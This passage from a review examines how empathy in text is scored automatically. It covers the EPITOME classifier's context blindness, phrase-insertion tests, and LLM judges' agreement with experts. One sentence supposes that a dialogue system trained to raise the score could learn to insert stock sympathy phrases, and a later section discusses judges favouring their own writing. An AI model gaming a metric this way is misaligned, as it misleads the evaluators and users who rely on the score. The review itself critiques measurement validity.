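Weak interpretations make up only 2.9% of the examples, so a model has little material from which to learn that level.

### From two texts to a score

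The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. One copy encodes the seeker's post and the other the reply, turning each token into a list of 768 numbers. Sharma and colleagues first trained both copies further on filling in missing words, using 6.4 million posts and 18 million replies from TalkLife, and then trained them on the labels.

The next step combines the two texts:

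H = R + softmax(R Sᵀ / √768) S

The matrix R holds the numbers that represent the reply's tokens, and S holds those for the post. Multiplying R by Sᵀ gives a score for each pair of reply and post tokens, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 for each reply token. The model uses these weights to mix the post's numbers and adds the mixture to the reply token's own numbers. One output layer then uses the result to predict the level, and another predicts whether each token should be highlighted as evidence. Each mechanism has a separately trained model.

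The formula lets the classifier use the post but doesn't force it to. R passes through the sum unchanged, so if the reply's wording is enough to predict most labels, training can leave the post with very little influence.

On test examples, the classifier assigned the right level to 79% to 93% of replies, depending on the mechanism and the platform. Its macro-F1 ranged from 63 to 74 out of 100. The F1 score for a level combines the share of replies at that level that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that level that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

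Sharma and colleagues then ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges and found that its scores were related to what seekers did next. Replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations got 45% more likes from seekers than replies with none. Seekers were also 79% more likely to follow a volunteer whose reply scored at least 1 in total than one whose reply scored 0. These are only associations, but few automated empathy scores have been compared with the behaviour of actual recipients. Strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, which is another reason not to add the three scores together.

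### A model without the seeker's post

Results in the original paper had already suggested that the post mattered little. When Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifier on replies alone, its accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any mechanism. Macro-F1 fell by 0.2 to 8 points, with the largest loss on explorations in the Reddit data.

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, pursued this with a much simpler model that never receives the post. For each mechanism, they collected the phrases that EPITOME's crowdworkers had highlighted in the training examples. The model splits a reply into sentences, measures how similar each sentence is in meaning to each collected phrase, and keeps the highest similarity:

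score(reply) = max sim(sentence, phrase)

This gives three numbers, one per mechanism, and a small classifier predicts the empathy level from them. The table compares the classifier's results with EPITOME's published results for Reddit.

| Mechanism | Accuracy, EPITOME | Accuracy, no post | Macro-F1, EPITOME | Macro-F1, no post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.4 | 88.3 | 74.5 | 59.5 |
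| Interpretations | 84.0 | 92.7 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorations | 92.6 | 95.3 | 72.6 | 61.5 |

The simpler model has higher accuracy on all three mechanisms, but its macro-F1 is much lower on two of them. This is typical of a model that predicts common levels well and a rare one badly. The two models' results also come from different random splits of the data, so small differences between them mean little.

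The simpler model was also better at highlighting the evidence, except for interpretations. In some cases it matched or beat EPITOME with only three stored phrases per mechanism, such as "I'm sorry" for emotional reactions. The researchers chose these phrases by looking at the test results, so the finding may not carry over to other data. This success is also less impressive because most replies contain no emotional reaction, and the correct answer for those is to highlight nothing. A baseline that always gives the most common answer scores 67.0 on the word-level measure for emotional reactions, compared with 53.6 for EPITOME and 70.3 for the simpler model with all its phrases.

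### "I'm sorry" in a software support chat

Lee and colleagues' second experiment tested EPITOME's own classifier. They took 1,000 conversations from PersonaChat, a collection of casual chat, and 1,000 from technical-support chats about Ubuntu. They inserted one of the three stored phrases for a mechanism into each reply, then counted how many replies the classifier labelled as empathic.

| Phrase inserted | Casual chat, out of 1,000 | Ubuntu support, out of 1,000 |
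|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: "I'm sorry", "I feel you" or "I know how you feel" | 997 | 992 |
| Explorations: "Why?", "What happened?" or "Why do you feel like that?" | 969 | 994 |
| Interpretations: "I feel the same way", "I know how you feel" or "I understand how you feel" | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations: always "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |

For emotional reactions and explorations, the surrounding conversation made almost no difference to the classifier, which had learned to detect an empathic style whether or not it suited the situation.

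The results for interpretations are less clear. If the researchers used the three phrases about equally often, the other two must have passed in roughly 55% of the casual chats and 17% of the Ubuntu ones. The phrases were the same in both, so something in the surrounding text affected the result, but it may have been the rest of the reply rather than the message it answered. Oddly, the classifier often rejected "I understand how you feel", EPITOME's own example of a weak interpretation, perhaps because the training data contained too few weak interpretations.

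Lee and colleagues assumed that every altered reply was unempathic and didn't ask people to check, but "I'm sorry" could be a good answer if someone in a casual chat had mentioned losing a job. They also gave no counts for the same conversations without the inserted phrases. Neither omission is likely to explain 992 emotional reactions in 1,000 conversations about Ubuntu.

A more serious defence of EPITOME is that natural replies are rarely so misplaced. On a mental health forum, someone who writes "I'm sorry" is nearly always answering bad news, so the style of a reply is a good guide to whether it fits the post. A researcher comparing average levels of expressed empathy across thousands of ordinary forum replies may lose little by using a classifier that ignores the post. The defence is weaker for dialogue systems, which can misread a message and produce fluent sympathy for the wrong thing.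 It fails completely if developers train a system to raise the score, since the system can then learn to insert the phrases that raise it. Lee and colleagues list several projects that had already used EPITOME to build or evaluate empathetic dialogue systems.

### Moving from volunteers' replies to chatbots' replies

EPITOME's examples are forum replies written by people. Replies by language models are usually longer, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found them more formulaic. In the code that accompanies the EPITOME paper, behavioral-data's *Empathy in Text-based Mental Health Support*, the training program cuts each text off after 64 tokens by default. That is roughly 50 English words, about a quarter of the average chatbot reply in the 2023 forum study, so a classifier with this setting would score only the opening of such a reply.

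Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that their classifier sometimes missed a short expression of sympathy in a reply that otherwise consisted of instructions, such as "Sorry to hear that! Try doing ..." Chatbots often answer medical questions in this form.

In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction*, Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tried a related detector on medical answers. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek 14 questions about disorders of the jaw joint and chewing muscles. Eight dental specialists rated the 42 answers for empathy from 0 to 2. The researchers also trained a BERT model on EPITOME's data and used it to score each sentence of the chatbots' answers.

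The article's detailed comparison lists 30 answers with a median specialist rating of 1 or 2. The detector gave 24 of them a 0. It agreed with the specialists on two of the three answers rated 2 (highly empathic), and on only four of the 27 rated 1. The article's text gives other counts that conflict with this list and with one another, but in all of them the detector rated the answers much lower than the specialists did. The abstract reports "strong concordance" for highly empathic answers, which is a strong claim to base on three answers.

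Some of the published examples suggest that the detector responded mainly to obvious phrases. Sentences beginning "I'm sorry" scored 1 or 2. A sentence acknowledging that the condition "can be frustrating" scored 0, while one saying that orthodontic treatment might help but wasn't a guaranteed cure scored 1.

Several things besides the move to chatbot text could have caused the mismatch. EPITOME gives each reply three labels, but this detector produced one score. Shehab and colleagues do not explain how they merged the labels or how they turned sentence scores into a score for a whole answer. They also removed punctuation from the training text, including the question marks that help to identify explorations. The detector was trained mostly on complete replies but was used to score individual sentences.

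The specialists aren't a perfect standard either. They had no training or shared examples for this task, and their reliability was only moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They may also have given credit for careful, thorough advice, which scores 0 under EPITOME's rules. Shehab and colleagues conclude that the detector and the specialists were measuring somewhat different things. That is probably right, and it is a good reason not to replace specialists with this detector.

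### Low scores for understanding

Ha, Lee and colleagues (*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, 2026) scored replies from three small open models to posts in EPITOME's dataset. They used EPITOME's classifiers and GPT-5-mini, which they prompted with the instructions written for EPITOME's crowdworkers. Each model wrote 200 replies per mechanism, and the table gives the range of the three models' average scores, out of 2.

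| Mechanism | EPITOME's classifiers | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.86–1.14 | 1.60–1.69 |
| Interpretations | 0.16–0.46 | 1.75–1.88 |
| Explorations | 0.02–0.32 | 0.90–1.15 |

The classifier's and GPT-5-mini's scores for interpretations differ by most of the scale. Ha and colleagues collected no human labels for these replies, so the results can't show which scorer was more accurate, and GPT-5-mini's scores may well be too high. But the classifier's scores look suspiciously low. EPITOME's crowdworkers gave the human replies from Reddit an average of 0.89 for interpretations, so if the classifier is right, the models showed far less understanding than Reddit volunteers did.

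One possible cause is the rule about shared experience. Volunteers on these forums can write "I also have anxiety attacks", and the crowdworkers counted that as a strong interpretation. If the classifier learned to rely on such statements, it would give low scores to language models, which can't truthfully make them. The low scores for explorations could arise because chatbots often put their question at the end of a reply, where a 64-token limit would remove it. Both explanations would be easy to test by having people label a few hundred of the replies.

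Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, retrained EPITOME's classifier on the Reddit data and tested it on language model replies. As a positive control, Jisun compared three models' replies to 40 emotional prompts with their replies to 40 neutral ones. The average scores for emotional reactions differed by between 3.1 and 4.8 standard deviations, depending on the model, so this part of the classifier can at least tell consolation from factual answers in language models' replies. The average scores for interpretations differed by about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations for two of the models and by zero for the third.

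Jisun then replaced every prompt with the same placeholder text and kept the replies as they were. The differences for emotional reactions hardly changed. Jisun reasonably took this as reassurance that the classifier was scoring the replies and not just reacting to sad prompts. The result also supports Lee and colleagues' finding, because a classifier whose results stay the same without the prompt can't be measuring whether the reply fits it.

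A finer test used 16 pairs of replies that differed only in the middle, where one reply named what the particular person was going through and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier gave the specific reply a higher score for interpretations in 11 of the 16 pairs, but the average difference of 0.12 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Jisun's volunteers did no better with eight hand-written pairs meant to differ in understanding, choosing the intended reply in 21 of 47 judgements. Such differences may be hard for anyone to detect reliably, or the pairs may not have differed as much as intended. Either way, there is no good evidence that this classifier can distinguish a reply that shows understanding of the person from a generic one.

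In the live chats described earlier, three of five trained models missed a difference that users had noticed. Neither that result nor the experiments by Lahnala and colleagues give much reason to expect better transfer.

### Tests to run before using a classifier

Testing a classifier on more examples from its own dataset can't reveal most of these problems and can make the classifier look better than it is. Jisun points out that a random split may put replies to the same post in both the training and test sets, so a fairer test keeps each thread in only one set.

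Swapping contexts is an easy way to test a classifier. A researcher attaches each reply to a message from another conversation and asks people to confirm which replies no longer fit. The classifier should give those replies lower scores than before. Lee and colleagues suggest adding cases such as "I got promoted!" answered with "That's terrible, I'm sorry." Some messages don't call for empathy, and the classifiers in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* are meant to predict which health questions do. Combining these predictions with empathy scores could keep a plain answer to a plain question from counting as a failure.

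Classifiers need to be tested separately on sarcastic and hostile replies, because these often use the same words as concerned ones. Lee and colleagues contrast "What's the matter?" with "What's the matter with you?" and expect their similarity model to confuse the two. Forum data contains too few sarcastic or hostile replies for overall accuracy to show whether a classifier labels them correctly.

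A researcher can test whether a classifier reads all of a long reply by moving the same sympathetic sentence from the beginning of a 300-word answer to the middle and then to the end. If the score drops to zero once the sentence passes the 64th token, the classifier is unsuitable for chatbot answers. Splitting the answer into shorter pieces avoids the cut-off, but the researcher then has to decide how to combine the scores. Taking the highest score lets one stock phrase determine the whole answer's score, while taking the average lowers the score for every sentence of medical information.

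Researchers should also publish results for each level separately. A classifier that never predicted a weak interpretation could still label 97% of EPITOME's examples correctly, although its macro-F1 couldn't exceed 67. Jisun's retrained version never predicted that level in testing. To find out whether a chatbot has improved from slight to clear understanding, a user needs a classifier that can recognise both, and needs to have checked this on human-labelled replies from that chatbot.

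## How closely language models agree with experts and crowdworkers

Training a classifier to recognise empathy takes thousands of labelled replies. A large language model needs far fewer, because researchers can describe the scoring scheme to it in ordinary words, much as they would to a human rater. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM annotator or LLM judge.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues compared three such models with experts and crowdworkers on the same conversations. They concluded that the models are nearly as reliable as experts and more reliable than crowdworkers. Other researchers now cite this finding to justify letting a model do the scoring, but it holds much better for some questions than for others.

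### What the annotator receives and returns

The prompt that Kumar and colleagues wrote has six parts.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | The model is an expert in empathic communication, assessing a supporter |
| Lessons | Seven short exchanges, each with a comment on what the supporter did and a better reply |
| Scored examples | Three examples from the same dataset, with scores from the experts |
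| Conversation | The text to score |
| Question and scale | For example, how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") |
| Final instruction | Answer with the number only |

The model returns a single number. For example, it might return "4" when given the message about the father's scan, the reply that asks which result the person dreads, and a question about encouraging people to say more. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that repeated runs would give much the same score. They also tried a prompt that had the model reason in writing before scoring.

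The lessons teach the model one view of good support, in which a supporter should acknowledge feelings before solving problems, ask permission before giving advice, and prefer open questions to yes-or-no questions. Someone who disagrees with that view, or who studies a service where people come for advice, would have to write different lessons and test the annotator again.

### Four schemes and 21 questions

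Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used the questions that belong to each one.

| Scheme | Questions | Scale | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Empathy, relevance, fluency | 1–5 | Chats between crowdworkers |
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions, interpretations, explorations | 0–2 | Reddit posts and replies |
| Perceived Empathy | How understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen the reply would make the recipient feel; emotional support; practical advice; effort | 1–7 | Personal situations and a stranger's written reply |
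| Lend an Ear | Validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding, unsolicited advice, turning the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions | 1–5 | Four-minute chats with a simulated person who has a problem at work |

The Perceived Empathy conversations come from the study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak described earlier. Kumar and colleagues devised Lend an Ear themselves. The problems in the 200 conversations ranged from awkward social moments to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

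Each of the three experts answered every question, giving 1,050 scores each. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three co-wrote the paper. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same material. The researchers reused the published crowdworker ratings for the three older datasets and collected new ones for Lend an Ear.

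People wrote all the supportive replies. The only language model in the conversations was in Lend an Ear, where it played the person with the problem. The study therefore didn't test how well a model scores a chatbot's replies, which is what most people who use LLM annotators want to know.

### The headline figures

Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. The last figure is the median of the 21 values in the preprint's main table, but the preprint's discussion section gives it as 0.20.

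A more important inconsistency is that a supplementary table, which also compares the models with the experts, gives mostly lower figures for Gemini. The medians below are calculated from that table.

| Model | Scored examples only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The 0.60 and the 0.53 appear to describe the same model with the same kind of prompt, so the difference is hard to explain. Both figures are well above the crowdworkers' 0.33. But GPT-4o with scored examples was closer to the crowdworkers than to the experts, so it is too broad to say that language models in general reached the experts' level. Having models write out their reasoning didn't reliably help, since it raised two medians and lowered the third.

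### Questions about behaviour and questions about understanding

Agreement varies widely between questions, which the medians don't show. In this selection, the first column of figures gives the middle value for agreement among the three pairs of experts, and the other two give Gemini's and the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts' median score.

| Question | Expert pairs | Gemini | Crowdworkers |
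|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
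| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter asked a question or gave advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding, because that depends on what the supporter meant and what the other person needed. For example, one expert might find "Each refresh feels as if it might end the waiting" perceptive, while another might find it presumptuous.

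Gemini tended to agree more closely with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the experts' kappas had a correlation of 0.67 with Gemini's and 0.17 with the crowdworkers'. Matthew Groh, the senior author, concludes in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

That is a fair rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. Experts agreed moderately well about relevance and dismissing emotions, but Gemini did badly on both. On interpretations, Gemini was closer to the experts' median score than most experts were to one another.

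Low agreement between the experts also doesn't prove that a question is too subjective to rate consistently. They had only a brief overview of each scheme and never practised together, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training would probably have raised their agreement. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) gives this some support. Its human raters were psychology students who had trained on a shared coding scheme. Of its four empathy questions, they and a language model agreed most on interpretation, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.60 for emotional reactions. The ratings covered only 50 utterances per question, and the conversations were psychotherapy sessions, so the contrast with the experts is suggestive at most.

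### Expert agreement instead of a correct answer

Kumar and colleagues judge each model's agreement with experts against how well the experts agreed with each other on the same question. Many other tests of LLM annotators treat the human label as the correct answer and count how often the model matches it, but Kumar and colleagues argue that empathy scores have no such correct answer. It would be unreasonable to fail a model for reaching a kappa of 0.30 with two experts who reach only 0.29 with each other, but if the experts reach 0.76, a model at 0.30 is missing something that careful readers can see.

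They also criticise the F1 score, the usual measure in tests that assume a correct answer. F1 can be high when nearly every reply has the same label. In the invented example from the first section, where both raters called almost every reply empathic, the F1 score for "empathic" would be 0.95, but kappa was 0.11.

F1 also gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose an expert scores seven replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a model scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7. The model has the order almost exactly right and is never more than a point away, but it matches only one score exactly. Its F1 averaged over the seven grades is about 0.10, while its weighted kappa is 0.89.

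F1 is misleading when schemes use different scales, because more grades mean more chances of a near miss, which F1 counts as a full disagreement. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME, which has three grades, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. But their average kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60).

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by reducing a scale to yes or no, but then the result depends on where they divide it. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowdworkers on how accepted a reply would make someone feel, and F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 across all possible cut-offs. A researcher could accurately report either number, giving readers opposite impressions of the same ratings.

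Kappa can also mislead when some labels are much more common than others, because it can be low even when two scorers rarely differ by much. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two language models scored advice on a four-grade scale. Their scores were within a point of each other for 99% of one set of 230 replies, but weighted kappa was only 0.59. If a paper publishes the full spread of scores beside kappa, readers can see whether a low kappa reflects large disagreements or uneven labels.

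### Twenty-one questions, but fewer than 21 qualities

Several of the questions turned out to be nearly interchangeable. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the scheme's other questions can predict. A variance inflation factor of 10 means that they predict 90% of it. Among the experts' scores, all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions had factors above 10.

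"Validated" and "affirmed" have similar meanings, so their overlap is unsurprising. The result for fluency is harder to explain, since a reply can be easy to read and show no understanding. Perhaps the experts formed a general impression of each reply and let it influence every score, as the office workers in *SENSE-7* may have done. Whatever the cause, nine high scores from Perceived Empathy provide much less evidence than nine separate findings would.

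However, the overlap doesn't explain the main result. Without the six near-synonyms from Perceived Empathy (understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen), the median in the main table is 0.64 for Gemini and about 0.53 for the experts.

### Is 0.60 really as good as an expert?

The 0.58 and 0.60 aren't quite comparable, because 0.58 is the agreement between pairs of individual experts, while 0.60 is Gemini's agreement with the median of all three. Taking the median removes some of each expert's quirks, so almost any competent scorer will agree with it more than with a single expert.

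A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each expert's score is a shared judgement plus independent error, and pairs of experts correlate at r, then another equally good expert should correlate with the average of k experts at:

r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

With r = 0.58 and k = 3, this gives 0.68. This study used a median, which removes slightly less error than an average, so its figure would be nearer 0.66. On these assumptions, Gemini's 0.60 is a little lower than a fourth expert would have scored, and its 0.53 is clearly lower. Kumar and colleagues mostly use the phrase "approaching" expert reliability, which is about right.

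Comparing a model with each expert separately avoids the problem. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, a trainee and a language model scored the empathy of answers to questions about eye problems. Kappa was 0.79 between the model and the senior doctor, 0.74 between the model and the trainee, and 0.65 between the two doctors. So a model can agree with individual professionals at least as well as they agree with each other. However, the model did worse than the doctors at judging whether an answer was complete, and neither doctor specialised in communication.

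### The crowdworkers' handicap

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation and suggest that untrained raters give supporters credit for meaning well. In one conversation, a supporter answered a complaint by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed, but others took it as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas the experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

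Unlike the crowdworkers, the model was given the researchers' own principles and three examples scored by the experts, which showed what these particular experts were looking for. In one of the paper's examples of Gemini agreeing with the experts, a supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" All three experts considered this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings, while a crowdworker considered it a strong one. But one of the seven lessons in Gemini's prompt criticises almost the same question, "Is there anyone else you can talk to about this?"

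The crowdworker may also have been right about another part of that reply, where the supporter mentioned reconnecting with an old friend. The crowdworker cited this as a strong interpretation, but the experts considered it weak. EPITOME's rules, which its crowdworkers had trained on, count a shared experience as a strong interpretation, whereas the experts worked from a one-line question. Crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations and experts in 20%, and some of that gap could come from crowdworkers applying the scheme as its designers intended.

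A fairer comparison would give crowdworkers the seven lessons and the scored examples, and would give one group of models only the question. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the models' lead comes from better judgement and how much from better instructions. Still, the instructions are easy to give to a model, while crowdworkers often don't read long guidelines, and that may be reason enough to prefer the model.

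### Dismissing emotions

Models agreed least with experts on whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, a behaviour that could do real damage. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.17, and no combination of model and prompt in the supplementary table exceeded 0.14. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.49.

Even if few supporters were dismissive, that probably doesn't fully explain the low kappa, because the experts scored the same 50 conversations and still agreed moderately well. Rare dismissiveness would make the scores uneven, which would lower kappa and let a handful of conversations change it a good deal. Dismissive remarks also often sound friendly. "You'll be fine" contains no hostile word, so a reader has to notice what it leaves unaddressed.

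Members of the same research group have since relied on this score. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised supporting a simulated partner, some with an AI coach. GPT-4o scored the 2,904 conversations on the six Lend an Ear behaviours. Coaching appeared to reduce dismissal by 0.43 standard deviations compared with no coaching. The paper cites the earlier study as evidence that models can score all six behaviours reliably, but GPT-4o's kappas for dismissal in that study were 0.11 and 0.05.

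Random scoring errors can't explain the reduction, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and such errors would tend to hide a difference. Something did change in the coached conversations, but agreement is so low that the change may not have been in what an expert would call dismissal.

The follow-up gives better support for the total score, which adds the three desirable behaviours and subtracts the three undesirable ones. The researchers showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the totals differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. At five points they chose it 73% of the time, and at ten points 93%. Rankings built from people's choices correlated with the model's scores at 0.75.

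The researchers deliberately picked conversations from the whole range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. No single behaviour's score significantly predicted people's choices, so the experiment doesn't support the score for dismissal. It does suggest that untrained people are more useful as judges than the first study implies, at least when they compare two conversations and the researchers combine many of their choices.

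### Crowdworkers were closer to the recipients

For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the recipients also said how the reply made them feel. Crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11).

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the match between crowdworkers' and recipients' scores means much. Recipients gave mostly 5s, 6s and 7s on the seven-point scale, perhaps because it seemed rude to mark down a stranger who had tried to help. If crowdworkers were generous for similar reasons, their scores would match the recipients' even if they had no better grasp of what the recipients felt.

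Crowdworkers may instead have been right about how the replies felt. People in trouble may also give credit for good intentions, and a clumsy message from someone who clearly cares can be comforting. Kumar and colleagues come close to accepting this in their follow-up, where they observe that recipients judge generously and may feel heard if they simply detect an intention to comfort.

Calculating a rank correlation is simple and could help to decide between the two explanations. Weighted kappa is higher when scorers use the same part of the scale, so shared generosity raises it but doesn't raise a rank correlation. If crowdworkers still matched recipients better on rank correlation, generosity alone couldn't be the reason.

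Because of how these six questions are worded, the result casts doubt on using experts as the benchmark. The questions ask whether "reading the response would make the discloser feel understood", or validated, or cared for. Answering them means predicting how a particular person would feel, and that person's own answer was available, so the argument that empathy has no correct answer is much weaker here. Three experts can agree at 0.60 about how a reply would make someone feel and all be wrong, and a model that imitates them will be wrong in the same way. Experts are a more sensible standard for questions about what a supporter did, such as whether they gave unsolicited advice.

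### Newer models and chatbots' replies

The three models in the study are now well behind the best available. The most similar study with newer models is *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max to score replies that GPT-5.6 had written to Reddit posts. Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies for three kinds of behaviour: soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing the user's view of who or what was to blame.

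The third column of the table contains estimates, calculated with the formula above, of how well another equally reliable rater would agree with the average of the two.

| Behaviour | The two raters | Expected for a third rater | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

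The models scored the first two behaviours well, though probably not quite as well as a third rater would have. On endorsement they appear to do better than a third rater, but the estimate of 0.40 is so uncertain (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64) that the difference may not be real. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding from such figures that models outperform people, for the same reason that applies to Gemini's 0.60. On a related measure, pairs of untrained raters agreed poorly, at 0.27 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing, which is consistent with the low agreement between crowdworkers and experts in the earlier study.

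A larger comparison was less favourable to models as scorers of chatbots. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score replies to 1,000 mental health conversations. Three people with psychiatric training scored the same replies. The models' average empathy scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 4.78 and the experts 3.96.

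Badawi and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with experts using two versions of the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect. For empathy, agreement was 0.84 to 0.91 when only the pattern of higher and lower scores counted, and 0.29 to 0.50 when the scores themselves had to match. A researcher could therefore use such a judge to find out which of two chatbots experts would consider more empathic, but shouldn't report a judge's 4.8 out of 5 as if an expert had given it.

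Even the figures for order need some caution, because the researchers first averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations, leaving each judge nine averages to rank. Claude's 0.91 has a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Averaging also cancels out mistakes about individual replies, so the result is weak evidence that a judge can pick out one cold reply in a thousand.

Results from elsewhere in medicine vary just as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that correlated a model's scores with experts' scores on various qualities. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

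Other researchers have applied the 2025 findings to models and settings that Kumar and colleagues didn't test. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used their prompt with Gemini 2.5 Pro to score chatbots that coach people to exercise, although the conversations in the 2025 study included no chatbot supporters. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) cites their work to support scoring Reddit comments with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than any of the three they tested. People also labeled some of the comments in that study, and they disagreed with the model mainly when a comment showed empathy for someone other than the original poster. The researchers added this point to the prompt. They then merged EPITOME's weak and strong levels into a single "yes" to make the scores more reliable, so a comment that only says "I understand how you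 feel" scores the same as one that demonstrates that understanding.

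## Where language models go wrong as empathy annotators

An LLM annotator that agrees well with people on average can still make important errors. Its scores may change when someone rewords the prompt. It may overrate text like its own, give nearly every reply a high mark, or score kindly worded replies highly even when they harm the recipient. Average agreement, such as the figure Kumar and colleagues reported, hides these errors, but researchers can test for each one.

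### New prompts and new models

A researcher can test how much the prompt matters by having the language model score the same replies under several reasonable prompts. If two chatbots swap places from one prompt to another, their ranking depends partly on the prompt.

Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, compared two prompts for having Llama 3 score the empathy of people who had written essays after reading news articles about disasters and other harm. The writers had rated how strongly they felt six emotions, including sympathy and tenderness, from 1 to 7, and the average was their empathy score. Llama 3's scores correlated with the writers' own at 0.41 when it was asked for a single empathy score, and at 0.44 when it was asked for the six emotions separately. The test used only 83 essays, so the difference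 could be chance.

Running the same prompt twice is a much easier test to pass. When Llama scored 1,000 of the essays twice with identical instructions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.99, but a badly worded prompt would produce the same bad scores both times.

Switching to another model can change the results greatly. Badawi and colleagues compared model and expert rankings of which chatbots showed more understanding. Agreement with the experts was 0.87 for o4-mini and 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 is perfect. These estimates are rough because there were only nine chatbots to rank, but a paper that validated o4-mini would still give little support for using Gemini.

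Results can also differ between versions of one company's model. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to find specific faults in answers to mental health questions. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.35, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both had 0.49. Two models used as judges earlier in the study were no longer available by then, so nobody could repeat their scoring. A researcher who keeps a set of human-rated replies can at least test each replacement model on it.

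### Judging its own writing

A model that rates its own replies highly may be right, because they may be better. The test for self-preference therefore needs human ratings of the same replies:

self-preference = (J_own − J_other) − (H_own − H_other)

J is the judge's average score and H is the human readers' average, each calculated separately for the judge's own replies and another model's. In an invented example, the judge gives its own replies 4.7 and the other model's 4.3, while people give them 4.2 and 4.1. Subtracting the human gap of 0.1 from the judge's gap of 0.4 leaves 0.3 points of self-preference. If the judge scored both models' replies higher than people did by the same amount, the result would be zero.

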